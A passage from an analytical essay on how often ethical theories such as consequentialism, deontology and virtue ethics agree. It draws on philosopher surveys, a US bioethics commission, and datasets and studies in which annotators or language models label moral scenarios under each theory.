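If the theories agreed in 5% of cases, the same errors would raise agreement between their supporters to 21.2%. Errors move both figures towards 50%.

The 78.8% agreement is well below the theories' own 95%, but only slightly below the 82% expected between two supporters of the same theory. For any two groups, the average agreement within the groups exceeds the agreement between them by (p − q)², where p and q are the shares of each group that give a particular verdict. For consequentialists and deontologists, the difference is about 13 percentage points on pushing and 4 on switching. Philosophers' verdicts therefore vary with their theories, but philosophers who share a theory also often disagree.

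People who hold different theories can make the same mistake in applying them, which can hide a conflict between the theories. If consequentialists and deontologists both find it repugnant to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they may agree not to do it even though their theories conflict.

A 2018 study of 273 people with philosophy degrees, by the psychologist Paul Conway and his colleagues, also found that those who identified as consequentialists were especially likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several. Neither this result nor the survey's shows that holding the theory led people to the verdict. A student who already thinks that the bystander should push may become a consequentialist because the theory supports that verdict.

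### The order of the questions

A theory's verdict on switching can't depend on whether someone has just read about a footbridge, but philosophers' verdicts do. Bourget and Chalmers compared people who saw the two trolley questions in different orders. Among those who gave a clear answer, 89% would switch if they saw the switching question first, and 78% if they saw the footbridge first. (One of their tables has these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it contradicts both their text and their next table.)

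The order of the questions mattered mostly for philosophers who refused to push. Of these, 84% would switch if they saw the footbridge case second, but only 67% would if they saw it first, perhaps because they had just refused to kill one person to save five and wanted to be consistent. Almost everyone who would push would also switch, whichever question came first.

If people saw the questions in random order, the overall difference of about 12 points means that at least 12% would have answered differently had the order been reversed. The share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall difference. The order effect is more than half as large as the difference on switching between consequentialists and the other two groups, which is about 20 points.

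Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had already found such effects in professional philosophers. In experiments published in 2012, they showed philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected philosophers about as much as the others. It also influenced whether philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, on which causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would not be. In 2015 they reported that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect for the cases they tested.

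Question order can affect which principles people endorse, so a researcher who asks about cases before theories might find a strong connection between theories and verdicts because people chose the theory that fitted the answers they had just given. Bourget and Chalmers looked for an order effect between the footbridge question and the question about theories and found none that was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their other results suggest that order effects as strong as the one between the two trolley questions are unusual, so the figures by theory are probably not just a product of question order.

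Philosophers also change their minds over longer periods. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. The share who would switch the trolley fell from 75% to 67%, and the share who accepted only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%. These changes are consistent with the link between consequentialism and switching, but the people who abandoned consequentialism may not be the same people who changed their answer about the trolley.

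### Abortion, punishment, genes and meat

The survey also covered practical questions that philosophers face when they vote, make medical decisions and buy food. Everyone answered the question about eating animals. Bourget and Chalmers put the questions about abortion, capital punishment and human genetic engineering to random groups of about 300, and let other respondents answer them too. The percentages below come from PhilPapers. The last column, calculated from them, gives the chance that two respondents with clear answers agree.

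| | Permissible | Impermissible | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | 82% | 13% | 76% |
| Capital punishment | 18% | 75% | 69% |
| Human genetic engineering | 64% | 19% | 64% |
| Eating meat | 48% | 45% | 50% |

Philosophers disagree more about eating meat than about pushing a man off a bridge. Two philosophers agree about eating meat 50% of the time, the lowest rate a yes-or-no question can produce. When the options are omnivore, vegetarian and vegan, they agree only about 40% of the time.

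The disagreement about eating animals is good evidence that serious moral disagreement doesn't require a contrived dilemma, but it isn't evidence of conflict between theories. All three answers to the question about animals permit a vegan meal, so anyone who can easily eat one can satisfy every philosopher who gave one of those answers. But in the footbridge case, no act satisfies both those who think the bystander ought to push and those who think he ought not to.

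Capital punishment lies between the two. A government that executes nobody satisfies both those who think executions are impermissible and those who think they are merely permissible. But Kant thought that justice *required* the execution of murderers. A philosopher who agrees with him has to answer "permissible", so the survey doesn't distinguish her from someone who would accept life imprisonment instead.

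Abortion is the issue on which philosophers agree most, and this agreement limits how much supporters of different theories can differ. Of 1,064 philosophers who gave a clear answer, 147 thought that abortion was impermissible. If the people who answered this question held the three theories in the same proportions as the whole survey, about 340 of them were deontologists. Even if all 147 opponents were deontologists, 57% of deontologists would accept abortion. The same reasoning gives minimums of 55% for consequentialists and 63% for virtue ethicists. So most supporters of each theory probably accept early abortion, at least if people who hold more than one theory are included. The groups who hold only one theory are smaller, and opponents could in principle be a majority in any of them.

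Religious belief strongly predicts opposition to abortion. The correlation between theism and accepting abortion is −0.65, which corresponds to 42% of the variation in answers, compared with 18% for the correlation of 0.42 between consequentialism and pushing. Believing that the mind is physical also correlates with accepting abortion, at 0.43. These beliefs may affect people's verdicts by affecting what status they give the fetus. Two deontologists can accept the same ban on killing innocent people but disagree about abortion because only one thinks that an embryo is a person. They would then disagree about what the ban covers, much as Kira's three utilitarian views differed on which animals count.

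Ethical theory may still matter to views on abortion. Bourget and Chalmers's list of the strongest correlations, which goes down to 0.35, does not pair abortion with any of the three theories, but a weaker correlation can still reflect a large difference. For example, the correlation between deontology and pushing is about −0.30, and 11% of deontologists accept the push, compared with 35% of everyone else.

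Philosophers may also agree because of what they share apart from ethics, such as politics. In the survey, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism. People with similar politics will tend to agree about capital punishment whatever ethical theories they hold. In polls at the time, a little over half of American adults supported the death penalty for murder, compared with 18% of the philosophers. A sample of ordinary Americans would therefore have reached a different verdict and agreed with each other less often.

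Younger philosophers were more likely to accept veganism (the correlation with year of birth was 0.27). Consequentialism implies the same things for people born in 1950 and 1985, but a younger consequentialist may know more about factory farms or be more willing to count chickens' welfare.

### What ethicists think of everyday conduct

In the PhilPapers survey, 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents. The difference is small, although one might expect specialists to represent their theories more faithfully than other philosophers do.

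An earlier survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments found a larger difference. It covered ordinary matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. The ethicists were also stricter about charity. Act utilitarianism is more demanding than common sense on both subjects, although a deontologist can condemn factory farming just as firmly.

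The researchers also asked what people did, and for some issues they checked the answers against records. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. Their conduct matched their opinions most closely for voting and least closely for charity. Inferring a theory's verdicts from its supporters' conduct would therefore make the theory seem more lenient than asking for their opinions would, especially about money. For example, an act utilitarian who thinks Alice should buy the bed nets instead of dinner may well eat out too.

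### A commission that agreed on cases

Jonsen and Toulmin, in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, describe agreement in a group that had to make decisions together, unlike survey respondents, who answer alone and whose answers have no practical consequences. The group was a national commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, who included doctors, lawyers, scientists and ethicists, and Toulmin was a consultant to it. The commission had to decide, among other things, when researchers may experiment on children and prisoners.

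According to Jonsen and Toulmin, the members largely agreed about what to recommend for particular kinds of research. When they explained their reasons, they appealed to different principles, and the agreement seemed to disappear. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were surer of their judgments about cases than of any principle behind them.

The example had real consequences, which makes it more persuasive than an answer about trolleys. But it is weak evidence of how often theories agree, because nobody recorded what each member's theory implied and compared it with the member's vote. The members also talked to each other for years and needed recommendations that most of them could sign. A member who thought an experiment wrong might have accepted it as a compromise, in return for stricter rules on consent, without agreeing with the others' verdict.

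The commission could also change its options. When asked whether researchers may experiment on children, it could allow studies with little risk, require a parent's permission, and ask for special review of the rest, rather than answer yes or no. Each condition removes something that some member objects to. Policy-makers can often add such conditions, while the bystander on the footbridge can't, so a commission will tend to find jointly permissible options more often than a philosopher with a two-option case.

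In the Belmont Report, the members also endorsed three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Jonsen and Toulmin could reply that these are too broad to decide anything without further judgment, and that a Kantian and a utilitarian would interpret them differently. That seems right, but the contrast between agreement on cases and disagreement on principles is then less sharp. The agreement on cases was also incomplete. David Louisell, a law professor on the commission, dissented from parts of its 1975 report on fetal research because they allowed some experiments that could not benefit the fetus.

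Later groups had more trouble agreeing. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, another US advisory body, agreed unanimously that nobody should use cloning to produce a child. But ten members favoured a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research, while seven favoured allowing it under regulation.

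## Everyday scenarios labelled by human annotators

Large surveys of philosophers have covered only a few moral questions. Computer scientists have paid people to write and label thousands of everyday scenarios, mostly to test language models. Some of these datasets are organised by ethical theory, so they seem useful for counting how often theories agree.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the first large dataset of this kind. The dataset contains 134,420 items in five parts, three of them named after ethical theories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote most of the items, and other workers checked the labels.

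| Part | Items | What annotators judged | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25,296 | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty said to follow from a role, is reasonable | Someone asks you to walk their dog, and you answer that the dog is sick |
| Utilitarianism | 22,818 | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod |
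| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | Whether a character trait fits what someone does | Eric holds the lift door for a man who is running towards it: "polite" fits |
| Justice | 26,547 | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | A cleaner deserves pay because she cleans her boss's house daily |
| Commonsense morality | 21,759 | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | Breaking into a building is wrong |

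### Why ETHICS has no rate of agreement

Each part has its own scenarios, so these labels cannot show how often deontology and utilitarianism agree. For example, the annotators who judged the excuses about the dog did not judge the scenario about Eric at the lift.

Giving every item to every annotator wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the answers aren't verdicts on whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden. "Polite" describes what Eric did but doesn't settle whether he had to do it. Many of the utilitarian items don't involve a choice. One compares learning on your birthday that you have cancer with learning it on your wedding day, and no ethical theory permits or forbids either.

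When a utilitarian item does involve a choice, its label can be the opposite of what utilitarianism implies, because Hendrycks and colleagues told annotators to consider only how pleasant the situation was for the main character. In the test that workers had to pass before writing these items, one question was about a mother who checks on her teenage son, and the instructions were to rank the outcomes for the mother, not the son. If an item compared Alice's £20 restaurant meal with buying bed nets, most annotators would probably find the meal more pleasant for Alice, although act utilitarianism requires her to buy the nets.

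The selection of items is another obstacle. For the deontology, justice and commonsense parts, five workers relabelled each item, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. For virtue ethics, all three workers had to agree about a trait. For utilitarianism, a majority of seven workers had to accept the ranking. The researchers wanted clear-cut items and warn against using ETHICS for moral dilemmas or for scenarios that divide people. They didn't save the raw data, so nobody can count the rejected items or check whether theories conflicted more often in them.

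A vote among five people doesn't remove every disputed item. If the wider population is evenly split over an item and the five workers judge independently, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time. If the population is split 80–20, the chance is 74%. ETHICS therefore probably contains some disputed items, though fewer than the workers originally wrote.

The share of wrong acts in the commonsense part is also artificial. Workers wrote one clearly wrong act for each act that was not clearly wrong, and the researchers balanced the longer scenarios, taken from Reddit, in the same way. Even if someone added verdicts for each theory, the agreement rate would depend heavily on this artificial share.

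### An audit of the labels

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both trained as academic philosophers, audited the ETHICS dataset. They drew 100 random items from each of the three parts named after theories and relabelled them. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarian labels. They found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology items didn't test ethics, because anyone who knew what was physically possible could answer them.

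These figures are rough because each part has only 100 items. The 95% interval for the 19% runs from about 12% to 28%. The disagreement is still striking, because the utilitarian task only involves judging which of two situations is more pleasant, and the researchers had already removed rankings that most workers rejected.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin raise a more basic objection that would apply even if every label were correct. Hendrycks and colleagues tested deontology with rules, utilitarianism with pleasure and virtue ethics with character traits, but each theory can count all three things as morally relevant. A rule utilitarian also cares about rules, but chooses them by their consequences. A consequentialist can define virtues as traits that have good results, and a deontologist can define them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty. The theories differ in which of these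 things is basic and how the others are derived from it. Some utilitarians also think that well-being includes more than pleasure.

The label "reasonable" in the dog example fits three theories, although the item appears under deontology. A Ross-style pluralist would accept the dog's illness as an excuse because the duty not to harm the dog outweighs the duty to help its owner. An act utilitarian would accept it because the walk would do more harm than good, and a virtue ethicist because a kind person wouldn't make a sick dog go for a walk. If most of the deontology items are like this, the theories may agree about nearly all of them, but someone would have to work out the other theories' verdicts to find out.

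Hendrycks and colleagues said they were testing knowledge of the factors each theory emphasises, which is a more modest aim than deriving the theory's verdicts. The objection therefore applies mostly to later researchers who treat the labels as verdicts.

### A Japanese version

*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) presents a Japanese counterpart with 77,896 items, built by the same method, so each theory again has its own items and task. Three or four workers checked each label, and the researchers excluded items on which the vote was split.

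In the utilitarian task, only the happiness of the person in the situation counts. One item pairs a sentence in which dry air dries a futon with one in which it makes someone thirsty. Annotators labelled the first as bringing more happiness, but neither sentence describes a choice.

JETHICS improves on ETHICS partly by including judgments that depend on Japanese customs, such as that it is unacceptable to sing a children's cartoon theme at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. Takeshita and Rzepka also report how well the checkers agreed in each part, using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was between 0.59 and 0.78 for every part except utilitarianism, where it was 0.18. They think agreement was low there because the workers relied on their own ideas of well-being, which vary from person to person.

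If that is right, workers find it hard to agree about what makes one person happier, and to reach a real utilitarian verdict they would also have to add up the effects on everyone else. But these kappas measure agreement between workers about a single label, so they don't show how often one theory agrees with another.

### Training a model on each part

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained one language model on the utilitarian items in ETHICS, one on the deontology items and one on the virtue items. They then applied all three models to the short scenarios in the commonsense part, to try to get each theory's verdict on the same acts.

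This took some improvisation, because none of the models had learned to say whether an act was wrong:

- The utilitarian model scored how pleasant a situation was. The researchers used 1,000 commonsense items to choose the score above which an act would count as acceptable.
- The deontology model had learned which duties go with which roles. They gave it the role "I am a human", followed by the act.
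- The virtue model had learned to match traits to behaviour. They had it choose the most fitting of 695 traits, then used a separate word list to look up whether that trait was positive or negative.

Takeshita and colleagues combined the three outputs using a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. It scores each act by how strongly each theory favours it, multiplies each score by the probability that the theory is true, and adds the results. They gave the three theories equal weight, partly because the PhilPapers survey had found roughly equal support for them among philosophers.

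The utilitarian model matched 76.5% of the commonsense labels, the deontology model 71.5% and the virtue model 77.1%. The combination matched 82.3%, which suggests that the models often made different mistakes.

Takeshita and colleagues don't report how often the models agreed with each other, and the models' accuracies give only a possible range. If two models match fractions *a* and *b* of the same binary labels, the fraction of cases on which they agree with each other is between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|. For the utilitarian and deontology models, that range is 48% to 95%. If their errors were independent, they would agree in about 61% of cases.

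Even an exact figure would be weak evidence about the theories. The commonsense part contains acts that nearly all the checkers judged alike, and most ethical theories probably imply the same verdicts. A model that faithfully applied act utilitarianism or deontology should therefore match far more than 76.5% of the labels. Takeshita and colleagues interpret the accuracies as a sign that each theory's verdicts correlate with commonsense morality. The training labels and the improvised conversions probably explain the gaps better. For example, a thief may well enjoy the money he steals, so a model that has learned to rate his pleasure could easily label the theft acceptable.

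The researchers also asked three doctoral students in philosophy whether the models' outputs fitted the theories. The students approved all 12 utilitarian outputs that all three could judge, 13 of 15 deontological ones and all 17 from the virtue model. This is more encouraging, but the models only had to rank pairs of acts from the commonsense part, where workers had written a clearly wrong act and a similar acceptable one. Almost any theory would rank such a pair the same way, so the models could pass without learning how the theories differ.

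Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that workers without specialist training made the labels, and that the labels don't directly follow the theories. They used ETHICS because they knew of no other dataset based on ethical theories. A better test needs annotators who judge the same scenario under several theories.

### The same scenario under five labels

*EALM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes MP-ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios written by ChatGPT. The researchers removed ungrammatical, illogical or highly political scenarios. Then 25 people who had taken ethics courses decided whether each remaining scenario was acceptable under commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each scenario received at least 20 votes, and the researchers kept it only if at least 90% of the votes agreed.

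This filter is much stricter than the one for ETHICS. If the wider population is split 80–20 over a label, at least 18 of 20 independent voters will agree 21% of the time, while at least four of five will agree 74% of the time. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether all five labels had to pass separately. If so, one disputed label was enough to remove a scenario.

The filter may raise or lower the measured rate of agreement between theories. It removes cases in which the annotators couldn't agree on what a theory implies, and theories may conflict unusually often in those cases. But it tends to keep cases that resemble textbook conflicts, because everyone who has taken an ethics course knows which answer to expect from each theory.

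Yu and colleagues have released 200 scenarios with their labels, but they don't report how often the theories agree. The nine scenarios printed in their paper give only a hint. Deontology and utilitarianism have the same label in seven of them, deontology and virtue ethics in eight, and utilitarianism and virtue ethics in six. All three theories agree in six, including those about taking a bribe and faking research data, which all three reject. They differ in these three:

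| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor withholds vital information to spare a patient distress | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Someone sells a forged painting to pay for a sick mother's treatment | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Someone confronts a friend about harmful behaviour, which may strain the friendship | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

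The researchers chose the nine scenarios as illustrations, so 7/9 is not an estimate of the rate for the whole dataset. An estimate from the 200 released scenarios would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if the rate is close to 78%. It would apply only to scenarios that ChatGPT wrote and the filter kept.

Some of the labels are also hard to defend. Few deontologists would forbid confronting a friend about harmful behaviour, and a utilitarian would normally approve if it was likely to help. The utilitarian labels for the doctor and the forger depend on facts the scenarios leave out. A patient who doesn't know about a serious illness may miss the chance to treat it, and the buyer of a forgery loses money that could also have paid for something important. The annotators may have approved of both acts because each obviously benefits someone.

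Even if all the labels are right, the theories may not conflict in the doctor's case. The label "acceptable" could mean that utilitarianism permits but doesn't require her to withhold the information, in which case telling the patient would satisfy all three theories.

### Two theories, 400 dilemmas

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge real disputes under two ethical theories. The disputes came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", and a language model shortened them. The human study was a preliminary check for their paper, *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, which is mainly about combining the judgments of language models.

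The annotators, recruited through the research website Prolific, rated the narrator's behaviour in 400 disputes from 1 (totally immoral) to 6 (totally moral), once for deontology and once for utilitarianism. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as acceptable. Each theory came with a short explanation and a question. The deontology question was whether a set of rules or constraints required, permitted or forbade the behaviour, and the utilitarianism question was whether the behaviour brought the greatest total benefit to the greatest number of people.

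Yuan and colleagues report that the human verdicts matched the models' combined verdicts in 56.25% of the disputes for deontology and 60.75% for utilitarianism. These figures measure agreement between people and models on each theory separately. The paper doesn't report how often the human verdicts on deontology matched the human verdicts on utilitarianism in the 400 disputes.

Nor can anyone work out the rate of agreement from the published percentages. Even if the models had reached the same verdict under both theories in every dispute, the human verdicts under the two theories could have agreed in anywhere from 17% to 95.5% of the disputes. The human verdicts would agree whenever both matched the models' verdicts or both differed from them, and the two percentages don't show how often either of these happened.

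The researchers do print human verdicts under both deontology and utilitarianism for ten other cases, which they gave to ten people from Asia and ten from Europe. In each group, the verdicts for the two theories matched in nine of the ten cases. For example, both groups thought that both theories permitted a student to report a classmate for cheating, and that neither permitted a father to tell his daughter the truth about Santa Claus.

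Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, nine matches out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

The two groups agreed less often than the two theories did. The groups gave the same deontological verdict in seven of the ten cases, and the same utilitarian verdict in seven. In one case, a man refused to keep his fiancée's cat after she broke up with him, which angered her. The Asian group judged him immoral under both theories, while the European group judged him moral under both. In another, a woman discovered that her boyfriend and her twin sister were seeing each other, and told him about her sister's genetic disease. The Asian group judged this acceptable under deontology but not under utilitarianism, and the European group judged the reverse.

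If the annotators had been applying the theories, the two groups would probably have agreed about each theory at least as often as the two theories agreed with each other. Instead, the verdicts depended more on which group was judging than on which theory it was asked to apply. With ten cases, this could be chance, and the groups may also have made different assumptions about the facts. But it is what we would see if people mostly gave their own opinion for both theories.

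### When annotators report their own morality

A one-line definition leaves a lot for an untrained annotator to work out. To apply utilitarianism to the man and the cat, she has to estimate how keeping the cat would affect him, his former fiancée and the cat, and compare this with his other options. To apply deontology, she needs to know which rules count. The instructions mention rules or constraints, individual responsibility and respect for human dignity, but don't list any rules. She can answer much faster by using her own sense of right and wrong. Yuan and colleagues may have encouraged this by telling annotators that a rating of 1 meant "you think" the behaviour is totally immoral.

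If annotators do this, theories will appear to agree more than they do. Suppose a share *w* of annotators ignore the definitions and give both theories their own verdict, while the rest apply the theories correctly. If the theories really agree in a share *A* of cases, the researcher will find

observed agreement = *w* + (1 − *w*)*A*

If the theories agree in 70% of cases, but half the annotators ignore the definitions and give their own opinion under both theories, the researcher will report 85% agreement. These annotators push the figure towards 100%, whereas philosophers who make independent mistakes in applying their theories push it towards 50%.

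Other errors could make the theories seem to disagree more than they do. An annotator who sees two questions side by side may assume that the researcher wants two different answers. She may also rely on caricatures in which utilitarians approve of anything that helps somebody and deontologists disapprove of anything awkward. The labels on the forged painting and the confronted friend seem to reflect such caricatures, although those annotators had taken ethics courses and Yu and colleagues had checked their understanding of ethics beforehand.

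Researchers could measure some of these errors by including cases whose verdicts are already clear, such as the surgeon who could secretly kill one patient to save five others. An annotator who marks the killing as immoral under act utilitarianism is probably reporting her own view. Researchers could use several such cases to estimate *w* roughly and correct the result. If the theories' labels matched in 90% of cases and half the annotators had ignored the definitions, the theories themselves would agree in 80%.

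## Language models asked to judge by each theory

A language model can label thousands of scenarios in an afternoon, and its training text contains far more moral philosophy than most paid annotators have read. Some researchers name a theory and ask the model which act that theory favours. Others ask the model for its own verdict and then which theory it relied on. Only the first method can measure how often theories agree, because it produces a verdict for each theory on the same case.

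### Three labels for 680 hard choices

An and Du told Claude Sonnet 4 which theory to use before it labeled the 680 difficult MoralChoice scenarios. For utilitarianism, Claude had to consider what outcomes to aim for; for deontology, what its obligations were and what it must never do; and for virtue ethics, what kind of person to be. These descriptions come from a Brown University guide to ethical decisions and don't specify which version of each theory to apply.

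The labels came out as follows:

| | First act | Second act | Share favouring the first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 398 | 281 | 58.5% |
| Deontology | 508 | 171 | 74.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 486 | 192 | 71.5% |

An and Du also give the phi coefficient for every pair of theories, so the earlier formula gives the agreement rates. For utilitarianism and deontology, phi is 0.54, and the share of scenarios in which both labels favour the first act is

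s = 0.585 × 0.747 + 0.54 × √(0.585 × 0.415 × 0.747 × 0.253) ≈ 0.553

agreement = 1 − 0.585 − 0.747 + 2 × 0.553 ≈ 77%

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| | Phi | Agreement if the labels were independent | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 0.54 | 54% | 77% |
| Utilitarianism and virtue ethics | 0.66 | 54% | 83% |
| Deontology and virtue ethics | 0.73 | 61% | 89% |

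All three labels favour the same act in 509 of An and Du's 680 scenarios, or 74.9%. The labels split in the other 171, which matches the figure of about 25% obtained by adding the three rates of disagreement and halving the total.

### Which label is the odd one out

When utilitarianism and deontology disagree, the deontological label usually favours the first act and the utilitarian label the second. The utilitarian label favours the first act in 398 of the 680 scenarios, the deontological label in 508, and both in about 376 (0.553 × 680). The deontological label therefore favours the first act and the utilitarian label the second in about 132 scenarios, and the reverse is true in about 22. Utilitarianism and virtue ethics show the same pattern, with the virtue ethics label favouring the first act in 102 of their 116 disagreements. Deontology and virtue ethics differ in only about 73 scenarios,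 and more evenly, with the deontological label favouring the first act in about 48 and the second in about 25.

In the three scenarios that An and Du print, the first act is to hold back. The second is to kill a wounded enemy, shoot an armed abuser, or help a dying mother end her life. If the second act is usually the one that breaks a moral rule, the labels fit the textbook contrast, in which utilitarians are more willing to break a rule for a good result.

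The utilitarian and deontological labels agree in 77% of scenarios overall, but the rate falls from 94% when the utilitarian label favours the first act to about 53% when it favours the second. Someone who knows that a utilitarian would break a rule can therefore infer very little from these labels about what a deontologist would say.

Each scenario has two acts, so when the three theories split, exactly one differs from the other two. The pairwise figures imply that the differing theory is utilitarianism in about 99 scenarios, deontology in about 55 and virtue ethics in about 17.

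### How the design moves the rate

Disagreement is higher because the scenarios are difficult and the chosen theories overlap little. If the three theories all agreed in 99% of the 687 easy MoralChoice scenarios, they would all agree in about 87% of the full set.

Offering only two acts can also create disagreement. The wounded enemy in the scenario cannot fight now but will soon be able to. Claude labeled killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice under the other two theories. The options don't include disarming him or taking him prisoner, which every theory in the version table would probably permit. The utilitarian label is doubtful even with two options, because an army that kills wounded soldiers gives its enemies a reason to do the same. A rule consequentialist would almost certainly keep the ban on killing them.

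*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examines options that a two-way choice leaves out. It reports scores from 0 to 100 for people and three models on criteria drawn from each theory, such as honesty for deontology and long-term utility for utilitarianism. GPT-5 averaged 93 for deontology, 85 for utilitarianism and 89 for virtue ethics, while people averaged 77, 74 and 73. These high averages make it plausible that many two-option dilemmas have a third option that all the theories could accept, though the scores aren't verdicts and the averages don't prove that any single alternative satisfied all three theories. An and Du's study can't measure how many dilemmas have such an option because it used forced choices.

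Having one model write all the labels may lower disagreement. Claude probably made similar factual assumptions under each theory, which is an advantage because people who disagree about a case are often assuming different facts. But Claude's own moral views may have influenced all three labels, as a human annotator's might. If Claude gave its own view under every theory in a fifth of the scenarios and applied the theories correctly in the rest, the true rate of unanimity would be 69% instead of 75%. A model can also increase disagreement by exaggerating the differences between theories because textbooks do.

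The selection of hard cases is probably the largest of these effects. The 25% figure therefore probably overstates the rate of disagreement about everyday choices, and overstates the rate of conflict between theories even more.

### Models reason better by some theories than others

If models apply some theories badly, the labels for those theories will contain more errors. *MoReBench* includes a smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, that tests how well models reason using five theories: Kantian deontology, Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. Contractarians think moral rules are the ones self-interested people would agree to if they bargained with each other.

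Each theory has its own 30 scenarios, so the set cannot show how often the theories agree. For each scenario, people trained in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote criteria for good reasoning that uses only the assigned theory. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and another expert reviewed the list. A language model checked the tested model's reasoning against the criteria. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 100.

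The 14 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 65.9 for Kantian deontology and 64.8 for act utilitarianism, but 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. The models also differed widely. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and a large Qwen3 model scored 74.7. Some of that spread may arise because the models were scored on their intermediate reasoning, and developers of closed models usually show only a summary of it.

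A score of 58 reflects how well a model's reasoning meets a list of criteria, not the percentage of its verdicts that are right. In a check on the main MoReBench scenarios, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so which verdict they defended made little difference to the score, and even good human arguments met only some of the criteria.

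Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the main benchmark underestimates models' moral reasoning. They found that 44% of its human-written lists of criteria broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. When they asked models to write such lists, those from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the human lists contained, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68–72.

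However, listing considerations may be too easy a test. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can list honesty and kindness as relevant without being able to work out which one decides the case, which it must do to reach a verdict.

Zhu and Lazar didn't re-examine the lists for the five theories, but similar faults in them could account for some of the gap between 66 and 58. The scenarios could too, because each theory had a different 30 and those for virtue ethics may have been harder.

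If the gap is real, it could distort rates of agreement. Suppose each pair of theories agrees in 90% of cases, and a model labels utilitarianism and deontology correctly 95% of the time but virtue ethics only 80% of the time, with independent errors. The utilitarian labels will agree with the deontological labels in about 82% of cases and with the virtue ethics labels in about 72%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that utilitarianism agrees less often with virtue ethics than with deontology, because the model makes more errors when labelling virtue ethics.

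An and Du's labels show the opposite pattern, with virtue ethics agreeing with each of the other two theories more often than those two agree with each other. If the virtue ethics labels contain more errors, the errors are probably not random. The question "What kind of person should I be?" gives a labeller very little to calculate with, so Claude may have judged by ordinary standards of decency instead, which often match at least one of the other theories. Virtue ethics may also really lie between the other two, and the labels don't show which explanation is right.

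An and Du also tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on split scenarios without mentioning any theory, and its choices matched the virtue labels best. They suggest that the model was biased towards virtue ethics, but a model that usually sided with two theories against one would produce the same result, because the virtue label is in the majority in about 154 of the 171 split scenarios.

### Naming a theory after the verdict

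When a model judges freely and then names a theory, that theory may have had no effect on the verdict. One way to test this is to change the named theory and check whether the verdict changes too.

Madur's five models had to label each of their yes-or-no judgments on the 100 scenarios with the theory behind it: utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. At least three-quarters of the answers named utilitarianism or deontology. Each model answered three times with extended reasoning and three times with little or none, and Madur compared the majority answers from the two settings. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the minimum number of scenarios in which the named theory changed but the verdict stayed the same.

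| | Named theory changed | Verdict changed | Only the theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | at least 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 8 | at least 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 1 | at least 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 6 | at least 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15 | 9 | at least 6 |

Across the five models, the verdict stayed the same in at least 39 of the 64 cases (61%) where the named theory changed. This doesn't show that the theories agree in those scenarios, because the model may have reached its verdict in some other way and then picked a theory that seemed to fit. Some of the changes in theory are also noise. When a model answered the same question three times in the same mode, the named theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, while the verdict varied in at most 7.

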